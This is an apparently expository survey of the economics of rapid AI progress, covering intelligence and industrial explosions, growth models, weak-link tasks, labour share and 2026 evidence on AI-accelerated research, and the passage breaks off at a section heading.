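# Economic output, ownership and the division of resources after a rapid rise in AI capabilities

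## From fast AI progress to the economy: the terms and the starting point

The economics of rapid AI progress is the study of what would happen to production, incomes and property if, within years rather than generations, machines could do nearly all the work that people now do. The economists, philosophers and AI researchers who write about it disagree on whether output would grow much faster, whether wages would rise or collapse, who would own the machines, and who could claim resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space. Some of these disagreements are only apparent, because writers use the same word for different things.

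Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. The cost condition matters because a system that drafts a contract for ten thousand dollars is no threat to a lawyer who charges two thousand. Forecasts differ a good deal depending on whether "work" includes physical work. AI that acts only through computers could replace an accountant but not a plumber, while AI with capable robots could replace both. Full automation is a stricter condition, in which machines can do every task that production needs, including making more machines.

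### Two explosions

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The idea goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 60s. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the modern version. AI systems improve the algorithms, better algorithms let the same chips run more or smarter AI systems, and those systems do more research. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends mostly on how much the algorithms improve when research effort doubles and the stock of chips stays fixed. If they at least double in quality, each round supplies enough new AI researchers to drive the next. If they improve by less, each round is weaker than the one before, and progress slows unless more compute is added. Compute is the computing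 power, in chips and data centres, needed to train and run AI. 80,000 Hours thinks the evidence from past research is consistent with either outcome, but that the loop has a good chance of sustaining itself.

Science as a whole could speed up even if that loop stalled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research institute Forethought, argues this by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On the trends of early 2025, AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year. Tenfold growth would come from the falling cost of running a model of a given ability, and the chips companies were adding would multiply that by 2.5. Once AI's contribution matched the human one, total research effort would grow faster than ever before, and the paper concludes that a century of technological progress would probably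 fit into less than a decade. Mathematics and computer science would gain most, while drug development and high-energy physics would gain less because they depend on slow or expensive experiments.

An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical production once machines can build and run more machines without human labour. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories can make about twice as much. Today a firm can spend its profits on more factories, but this doesn't create more people to work in them, so the extra factories soon stand idle. If the firm could also build robotic workers, it would no longer face that limit. 80,000 Hours cites modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each raise growth to 30% a year.

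Either explosion could happen without the other. AI might become brilliant while robots stayed clumsy or regulators kept them out of factories. 80,000 Hours suggests that, past some point, everyone would already have the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking every small decision, so one more chip would earn less than it cost.

The economist Robin Hanson makes the opposite case in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argues that factories can already double physical capital in weeks or months, and that only the slow growth of the human workforce limits them. Machines as able as people would remove that limit, even if they never improved, and he thinks the economy might then double every month or so. He is sceptical of the intelligence explosion because people can imagine thousands of such feedback loops, but perhaps five in history have changed the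 pace of growth. One difficulty with his ordering is that somebody must first build machines that match people at nearly everything, and that may happen through AI doing AI research.

### Output, income, wealth and control

Even if both explosions happened, they would determine only how much the world produces, not how income, wealth and control are divided. Output is what an economy produces in a year, income is the proceeds people receive from it, wealth is the assets they own, and control is the power to decide what to do with those assets.

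A hypothetical town has one company. It produces $10 million a year, pays $6 million in wages and earns $4 million in profit. The workers' pension fund owns half the shares and the founder owns the other half, but only the founder's shares carry votes. The company then acquires machines that can do almost everything. Output rises to $100 million a year, wages fall to $5 million and profit rises to $95 million.

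Output has grown tenfold. Labour's share of it has fallen from 60% to 5%, yet the workers are richer than before, because their half of the profit raises their total income from $8 million to $52.5 million. Without the pension fund, they would have only $5 million. The fund and the founder still own half the company each, but control has shifted to the founder. When the company depended on its workers, a strike could stop it, so she had to bargain. Now she can ignore a strike, pay no dividend and put the whole $95 million profit into more machines, leaving the workers with half of a fortune they cannot spend.

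### Growth rates, inputs and shares

Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. At low rates, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so output growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. At higher rates the exact formula is more accurate. It is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a decimal, and it gives about 2.6 years for growth of 30% a year. "Explosive growth" usually means world output growing by at least 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate.

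Growth at a fixed rate is exponential however high the rate, since each doubling takes as long as the last. In superexponential growth the rate itself keeps rising. An economy whose doublings took 20 years, then 10, then 5 and so on would on paper reach infinite output within 40 years, so something has to stop it, and the interesting disputes are about what and how soon. (Some papers keep the word "explosive" for superexponential growth alone, which makes them easy to misread.)

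A production function is a rule that gives output from inputs, as a bakery's loaves depend on its ovens and bakers. Double both and the bread doubles, which economists call constant returns to scale. Double only the ovens and the bread rises by much less. In the common Cobb-Douglas form,

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α),

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is the exponent on capital, often set near one third. With α at one third, doubling capital alone raises output by about 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26.

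The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a producer can replace one input with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is above 1, the inputs are gross substitutes. When driverless taxis get cheaper, for example, a taxi firm buys so many more of them that their share of its spending rises and the drivers' share falls. If it is below 1, the inputs are gross complements. When ovens get cheaper, a bakery still needs almost as many bakers, so the ovens' share of its spending falls and the bakers' share rises.

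The same machine can complement some workers and substitute for others. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, gives the example of the mass-produced car, which raised the pay of machinists and designers and cut that of saddle makers and stable hands. The wage debate centers on which effect would be larger across a whole economy. Complementary tasks also create weak links, which are tasks that production needs but nobody has automated or sped up. For example, if an AI system designs a drug in an afternoon, the drug still has to go through a clinical trial.

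The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. A bakery that earns $100 after paying for flour, and pays $60 of it in wages, has a labour share of 60%. In 2008, Hanson put wages at about two thirds of all income in rich countries.

### What the historical record contains

Hanson reads human history as a few long stretches of steady growth with abrupt jumps between them.

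| Era | Doubling time | Rough annual growth | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 0.0003% | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 0.08% | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | 4.7% | 10 |

The economy grew between 60 and 250 times as fast in each new era as in the one before, and each switch took less time than the economy had previously taken to double. Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that if a third switch followed this pattern, the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a week and a month. His own ratios give about three weeks to three months.

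Hanson's forecast is based on two transitions, and its oldest figure is uncertain. He gets the doubling time of 250,000 years by assuming, perhaps correctly, that the human population rose steadily from about 10,000 to about 4 million over 2 million years.

The recent record is far better, and its most striking feature is how little the pace has changed. Rich economies have grown at about 2% a year per person for some 150 years. In the United States the trend since 1870 is 1.9%, on a chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that 80,000 Hours reproduces. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that time without bending the line much. (Hanson's 4.7% is higher partly because it counts total world output, which includes the growth of population.)

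Whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps is still disputed. On the smooth view, which 80,000 Hours adopts, more output long supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further, so the growth rate rose gradually as the economy grew. On this view, growth was steady over the past century because population stopped keeping pace with output, and AI systems and robots would restart the acceleration because output can buy more of them, much as it once supported more people. On Hanson's view, growth is normally steady, with very rare jumps to a new steady rate. He points out that world output from 1950 to 2003 shows little sign of acceleration.

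Estimates of output thousands of years ago are too rough to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. Both accounts fit the fact that growth was near zero, then tiny, then fast, but they differ on what to expect next. If growth accelerated smoothly, an explosion would look like a return to the earlier pattern once machines can replace workers. If it rose in steps, an explosion would look like a rare event, and two or three precedents are too few to predict its timing with any confidence. On either account, 2% growth is not guaranteed to continue, though 150 years of it is a good reason to ask for strong evidence before expecting 30%.

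### The position in late 2026

The best evidence on whether an intelligence explosion has begun comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and believed that AI's help with the research explained much of it (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

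*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a central estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on a benchmark index are growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

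Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a doubling implies a much larger increase in research labour. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress sped up, it must have sped up by more than the total did, perhaps to two to three times its earlier rate. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas production function, progress rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the progress needs four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

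The result depends on those equal weights. If labour had a weight of two thirds, the middle step would give about three to five instead of four to nine. Still, any version of the estimate is far above the 3–30% boost to researchers' productivity that 80,000 Hours estimated earlier.

On Cotra's figures, ten times the labour only doubles the rate of progress. An explosion in AI capabilities would require that speed-up to keep growing. Cotra thinks it could, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR, by Lorica's account, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, but it also judged that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. A year of progress at double speed could be a one-off increase or the start of a runaway acceleration. A further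 rise in the rate would distinguish the two, ideally on messy tasks as well as ones with clear answers.

Meanwhile, American production looked ordinary. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to official figures reported in *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026). The actual gain that quarter was about 0.9%, and single quarters are erratic. Over the full year, output per hour rose 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), a pace at which it would double in 33 years. In manufacturing, where an industrial explosion should be visible early, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter.

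These numbers are good evidence that no industrial explosion was under way in the United States. They are much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could run for months inside a few data centres without changing daily life. They are also what we would expect if AI never did much for growth.

Employee pay and benefits fell to a record low of 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 with less than half of US income going to workers, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*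 reports that a separate official measure also hit its low, in the second quarter.

Most of the decline in labour's share of income came before today's AI systems existed. The chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts labour's share of nonfarm business income at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001. AI may have added to the latest drop, but we cannot separate its effect from other causes using the national figures. A rising share would not have ruled out an explosion either. 80,000 Hours expects wages to boom in the early stages, as the tasks that AI cannot yet do become bottlenecks.

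## Why growth could become explosive once machines replace labour

In standard growth theory, saving adds machines but not workers, so each extra machine adds less to output than the last. The case for explosive growth is that full automation would remove this limit. How fast the economy would then grow depends on a few numbers, some of which economists know much better than others.

### Why saving alone cannot keep an economy growing

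Capital grows when investment exceeds wear and tear. If people save a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, the yearly change in capital is

ΔK = sY − δK.

In a Cobb-Douglas production function with α at one third and technology and labour fixed at 1, output is the cube root of capital. An economy that saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital each year will build up to 8 units of capital, which produce 2 units of output. It then saves 0.4 units a year, just enough to replace the 0.4 units that wear out, so capital and output stop growing.

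Saving more raises output to a higher level, but growth then stops again. At a saving rate of 40%, that level would be 41% higher. Lasting growth has to come from better technology, mostly the kind that makes each worker more productive. The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025) estimates that this kind of technology has improved by about 2% a year in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution.

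### Machines that build machines

Under full automation, physical work included, twice the capital gives twice the output:

Y = AK.

Here A is output per unit of capital per year or, in Trammell and Korinek's reading, how many machines a machine can build in a year. Putting this into the equation for capital and dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = sA − δ.

Nothing in that formula shrinks as capital piles up, so growth continues even if nobody ever invents anything again. It need not be fast, though. With A at one third, roughly today's ratio of output to capital, and depreciation at 5%, the results are:

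| Share of output saved | Growth per year | Doubling time | A needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | 42 years | 1.75 |
| 50% | 11.7% | 6.3 years | 0.70 |
| 100% | 28.3% | 2.8 years | 0.35 |

At an ordinary saving rate, this fully automated economy grows more slowly than today's. Even if it saved all its output, its growth rate would fall just short of 30%. Full automation can keep growth from running out, but whether that growth is explosive depends on the saving rate and on A.

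A would probably not stay at a third. A robot that costs $60,000 and does $60,000 worth of work a year has an A of 1. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that a digital worker would cost about $15,000. That was the price at the time of enough hardware to perform about 10^15 operations a second, which is one estimate of the human brain's speed. They calculated that at this price, output would grow by 30% a year if the economy saved about 20% of its output.

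That result is sensitive to its inputs. It assumes AI software as efficient as the brain, and the $15,000 does not include a robot body. Under the same formula, a cost of $50,000 per worker would raise the required saving rate to about 46%. The calculation also treats depreciation as small compared with 30% growth. If chips and machines lost 20% of their value each year, replacing them would absorb about two thirds of the growth.

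People might also change how much they save. When A is high, saving earns a high return, which encourages people to save more but also lets them reach a given target while saving less. Income would shift towards owners of capital, who currently save more than wage earners, although much of the capital may belong to retirees who want to spend their wealth. Trammell and Korinek show that if A keeps rising, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating, unless the value people place on further consumption falls ever faster as they get richer.

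Growth becomes superexponential when A rises. At a saving rate of 50%, growth passes 30% a year once A reaches 0.7. That would take about 37 years if technology improved A by 2% a year, or 8 years if it improved A by 10% a year.

Robin Hanson built a model of this kind in his 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. At first, expensive machines do only the jobs where their advantage over people is greatest, but eventually they do most jobs. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, output in his model grows 4.3% a year before this shift and around 40% a year after it, roughly the rate at which he assumed computing was improving.

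Trammell and Korinek use a model based on Hanson's to show that full automation doesn't require machines to get cheaper. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs $1 million, or $150,000 a year in interest and wear. No firm would buy one to replace a worker who earns $60,000. But if wages rise 2% a year and the robot's price stays the same, the robot becomes the cheaper choice after about 46 years. A higher price would delay the switch, but ordinary growth would still eventually make the robot worth buying.

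### Land, energy and metals

Even if robots can build more robots, they can't build more land, so natural resources could still limit growth. Trammell and Korinek note that these resources currently earn less than 5% of income, and that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the earth's surface as sunlight. If resources kept a fixed share of income, the long-run growth rate under full automation would be the rate of technological progress divided by that share. Progress of 1% a year and a resource share of 5% would give growth of 20% a year. Without full automation, the same progress gives growth of about 1.5% a year when capital earns a third of income and population is constant.

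In this version, land makes growth exponential rather than superexponential, but still far faster than today's. This result depends heavily on the resource share staying small. If that share were 10%, growth would be half as fast. If machines and resources are gross complements, the share would rise as machines multiplied, until output could grow only as fast as people and machines learned to get more from each acre and ton of ore. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit of this kind is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. That seems right for energy, but it has little bearing on local obstacles such as planning permission.

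Trammell and Korinek report that capital and labour remained gross complements as of 2025, and that the supply chains for robots and computer equipment showed little sign of a growth explosion. The condition for the AK model had therefore not yet been met, but this evidence doesn't show what would happen if it were.

### When machines also do the research

So far technology has improved at a rate set from outside. An idea production function explains that rate. In the standard form, which comes from the economist Charles Jones,

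g_A = c · R^λ / A^β,

where g_A is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other. The exponent β is positive when ideas get harder to find.

The ratio λ/β matters most. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates it at about one third for the American economy as a whole, which means each doubling of technology has taken about three doublings of research effort.

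Suppose machines take over research while production still needs people. Research effort then grows with the stock of machines, and the stock of machines grows with output. When technology doubles, output and research effort double too. But for technology to double again, research effort must double three times, and it has doubled only once (or one and a half times, if capital has its usual exponent of a third). Research therefore speeds up for a while and then slows.

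Suppose machines take over production as well. If α is the exponent on capital, a doubling of technology eventually produces 1/(1 − α) doublings of capital, because the extra output pays for machines that produce more output. Growth becomes superexponential when that number exceeds β/λ, the number of doublings that research needs. Rearranged, the condition is

λ/β + α > 1.

With α at one third, the left side is about 0.67, and growth does not accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition in different notation and calculate that any α above about 0.68 is enough for acceleration. If automation is complete and natural resources keep a 5% share, α is 0.95, which gives 20 doublings of capital when research requires 3.

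Trammell and Korinek regard the automation of production as the more robust route to fast growth because it works even if ideas are very hard to find. Copying a factory requires no new ideas. Automating research alone leads to fast growth only if λ/β is high enough, and estimates of that ratio differ enormously between fields. For the economy as a whole it is a third, or about three fifths in a study that corrects for the fall in researchers' average ability as their numbers grew. AI would avoid that fall because a lab can copy its best model. For semiconductors the ratio is about 5, though that estimate counts any help from other industries as the work of chip researchers.

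Even a temporary surge in research could matter a great deal. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips was doubling every ten months. Even if a surge on that scale eventually faded, it might last long enough to produce the robots that automate everything else.

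Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. They warned against high confidence in this estimate because it relies on extending growth models far beyond the conditions in which they have been tested.

### What a model's infinity means

The simplest superexponential path comes from assuming that the growth rate is proportional to output itself, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast:

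(1/Y) · dY/dt = kY, which means dY/dt = kY².

Dividing both sides by Y² and adding up the changes from time 0 to time t gives 1/Y0 − 1/Y(t) = kt, where Y0 is output at the start. Solving for output,

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t).

This curve is a hyperbola. The starting growth rate is kY0, and output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY0). An economy that starts out growing 2% a year reaches that point in 50 years. Its first doubling takes 25 years, the next takes 12.5, and the one after that about 6. Its growth rate doesn't pass 30% until year 47, so the economy would look unremarkable for most of that time.

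Some growth models reach infinity at a finite date. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains that something outside the model must take over before that date. Until that happens, the curve can still be a good description, and because it climbs so steeply, even a short stretch of it may cover a huge rise in output or capability.

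Ord also shows that the infinity is partly an artefact of the equations. The models let each improvement feed into the next instantly, but an AI system has to finish training before it can help to build its successor. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If every generation took six months and was ten times as capable as the last, capability would rise ten-billion-fold in five years, but it would still be finite at every date. Reaching infinity in a finite time requires infinitely many generations, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough that all the generations add up to a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years, and then think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings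 fit into four years.

Ord thinks generation times will reach a minimum, since building chip factories and training models takes time however clever the designers are. Growth would then be superexponential while generation times were falling, settle into a very fast exponential, and finally level off. The intelligence explosion I. J. Good described would end, but perhaps only after most of the consequences people worry about had occurred. Ord notes that merely running AI research at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress each year.

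His analysis also makes forecasting harder. Suppose a measure of capability grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Those figures fit both a hyperbola and a milder curve that never reaches infinity. Forecasters can't tell the two curves apart from measurements over a limited range unless they already know the form of the equation.

### Loops that are too weak alone

The models above have only one kind of technology. In reality, better software helps to design chips, better chips run more software, and both earn money that pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors linked in these ways. In this model, growth becomes explosive if two kinds of feedback are together strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. One is technological,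 from research in one sector to research in another. The other is economic, from higher output to more spending on research.

In a hypothetical example, a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of further software progress by 0.6%. Because that is less than 1%, software progress would slow down if this were the only feedback loop. A 1% improvement in chips adds another 0.3%, and chip research likewise speeds up by 0.6% from better chips and 0.3% from better software. When both improve by 1%, each therefore speeds up by 0.9%, which is still too little to prevent a slowdown. If the improvements also raise revenue, and the revenue buys laboratories and data centres that add 0.2%, the total is 1.1% and progress accelerates, although no single loop could have sustained it. With many sectors, progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of such numbers exceeds 1.

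In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The low 5% figure suggests that growth could become explosive without robots first taking over most physical work.

But the simulation starts from full automation of software research and doesn't predict when that will happen. It also extends the trends far beyond the observed range. Given Ord's argument, "singularity" is best read as growth that becomes extremely fast until something outside the model stops it. The result depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find in each sector, how much one sector's discoveries help another, how much new output goes back into research, and how fast automation advances. According to the paper, tasks that resist automation, the weak links discussed in the next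 section, do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

The most important of these inputs is the return to software research, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the return is above 1, the software loop can sustain itself without help from other sectors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, based on software efficiency growing at 0.92 log points a year (about 2.5-fold) and research staff growing at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold).

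Both numbers are uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model. With Tadepalli's figure for staff, those would imply returns of about 0.5 and 2.7. Research also uses chips. If chips made up two thirds of research input and grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for the total stock of chips, Tadepalli's return would drop to about 0.85. It is therefore unclear whether software progress can sustain itself, and a singularity in six years is one of several plausible outcomes.

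### Can a million researchers work at once?

All these models assume that more researchers always mean faster progress. Duplicated work may reduce the gain from each doubling of researchers, but every doubling still speeds progress up by the same proportion, with no upper limit. Philip Trammell, co-author of the survey, now thinks this is implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A second identical factory doubles the number of cars made, but a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds no new knowledge.

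He gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process using the results. AI research has the same problem. Parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts, and adding chips allows more runs at once but doesn't shorten any of them. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

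Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time. Examples include accurate simulators and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them. If a lab has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000, the other 900,000 add nothing. If the number of researchers then grows tenfold in a year while the lab's capacity to coordinate them doubles, useful research effort only doubles.

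The outcome depends on how fast that capacity improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard results hold. If it lags behind that number but improves faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just enough to support steady growth, automating research raises the growth rate once but does not make it keep rising.

There are good replies, several of them from Trammell himself. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share every file and result, so switching from people to machines might raise the ceiling a great deal at once. Each researcher might also get better, which needs no extra coordination. Developers could eventually train AI researchers to think in more varied ways than a human team does, though at present copies of one model tend to share blind spots. These replies make a large speed-up likely, but they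 don't show that the ceiling would keep rising as fast as the number of researchers, which a runaway loop requires.

Historical data can't settle this, because research effort has never grown fast enough to test the ceiling. Trammell and Korinek note that Bloom's estimate gives only the ratio of λ to β. The same ratio could come from research that is easy to divide but runs out of ideas quickly, or from research that is nearly impossible to divide but barely gets harder. Adding many AI researchers would help a lot in the first case but hardly at all in the second. Trammell proposes an experiment that an AI company could run now, in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

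The objection is much weaker against automated production. Robots that build identical factories side by side don't need to avoid repeating each other's work, so the AK model still holds even if research reaches a limit. Growth then depends on how fast factories can copy themselves.

### More workers or better ones

Most models of the research loop measure AI progress by efficiency, meaning how much work a given stock of chips can do. Ord points out that in such a model the quantity of AI labour explodes while the AI's intelligence stays the same. He regards the model's result as something of a lower bound, since real developers can also raise intelligence. But he doubts that unlimited efficiency would produce a system that excels at everything. Current training works best where a computer can check the answer, and in other fields performance might level off however much computation the system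 had.

Tadepalli objects that the usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In this model, research takes off only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

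He estimates the return on capability at 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency and a threshold of 1. When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he says this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

The capability figure looks less secure than it sounds. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He assumes that a model that can manage tasks of a given length can also do every shorter research task. But Ord argues that a system could have an infinite time horizon and still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job, because an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. If research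 depends on skills that the test leaves out, capability may be the tighter limit after all.

One of those skills is research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this skill, and estimates that the value an AI system gets from each unit of experimental compute doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, had used a figure of about 8 points. With the faster rate, better taste alone is enough for a runaway loop in 88% of that model's simulations, up from 51%. This is the best evidence against the idea that AI would supply only more labour, though it relies on the assumption that the unmeasured parts of taste improve at the same rate.

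Cunningham and colleagues use the same index to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They calculate that, for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9% and rising. A doubling every 4.6 points is about 15% a point, which is right at the threshold, but it applies only to research spending on experiments run by AI.

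Crossing the threshold would not guarantee faster economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help to produce everything else. The research loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at mathematics, code and its own training while remaining mediocre at running a hospital or a building site. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

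## Why tasks that resist automation could hold growth down

An AI system that writes excellent code but can't look after patients leaves the patients to people. If an economy needs both, cheaper code helps less and less. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist behind the standard idea production function, thinks this problem will delay the large gains from AI by decades. As Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), people have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. (After finishing the essay, Jones took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic from 30 June 2026.)

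### Why free software would add only 2%

A task is a weak link if output stays finite even when the supply of every other task is infinite. All tasks meet this definition in the production function

Y = (Σ aᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1.

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, aᵢ is its importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The function is easiest to understand when σ is one half:

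1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …

Tasks that resist automation could limit growth in the way that slow legs limit a journey. A journey takes as long as all its legs combined, so even if the flight were instant, the whole trip would still take at least as long as the drive to the airport.

Suppose machines make one task free, so that its supply becomes infinite and its term drops to zero. In a competitive market, each term's fraction of the sum equals that task's share of spending, s. The sum therefore falls from 1/Y to (1 − s)/Y, and output rises to

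Y′ = Y / (1 − s).

Software is about 2% of American output, so infinite software would raise output to 1/0.98 of its present level, a gain of about 2%.

For other values of σ, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). That exponent makes little difference for software but a great deal for larger shares of the economy:

| σ | Gain from infinite software (2% of output) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (one third of output) |
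|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |

At σ = 1, either gain would be infinite. According to Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the published version of Jones's essay puts cognitive labour at half of all inputs and gets a gain of 19%. That gain matches a σ of 0.2.

The same arithmetic produces what economists call cost disease. Suppose half of all spending goes on tasks that machines do, σ is one half, and the machines become a hundred times better. Output rises by 98%, and the machines' share of spending falls to 1%. A second hundredfold improvement then adds only 1% to output. Spending has moved to the tasks that people still do, so growth falls towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones developed this argument with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones.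 They also noted that growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research.

### What past automation did for growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit this kind of model to American private business from 1950 to 2023. In their model, a firm gives a task to machines once machines cost less than people. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so switching adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep getting better at the task and people hardly do.

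One paper measured automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was. By the tool's estimates, machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Combined with official productivity data, these estimates imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87% lower.

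These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true automation rate was half as high as estimated, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1 points. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the "key 'weak link'" in their results.

### Two simulated futures

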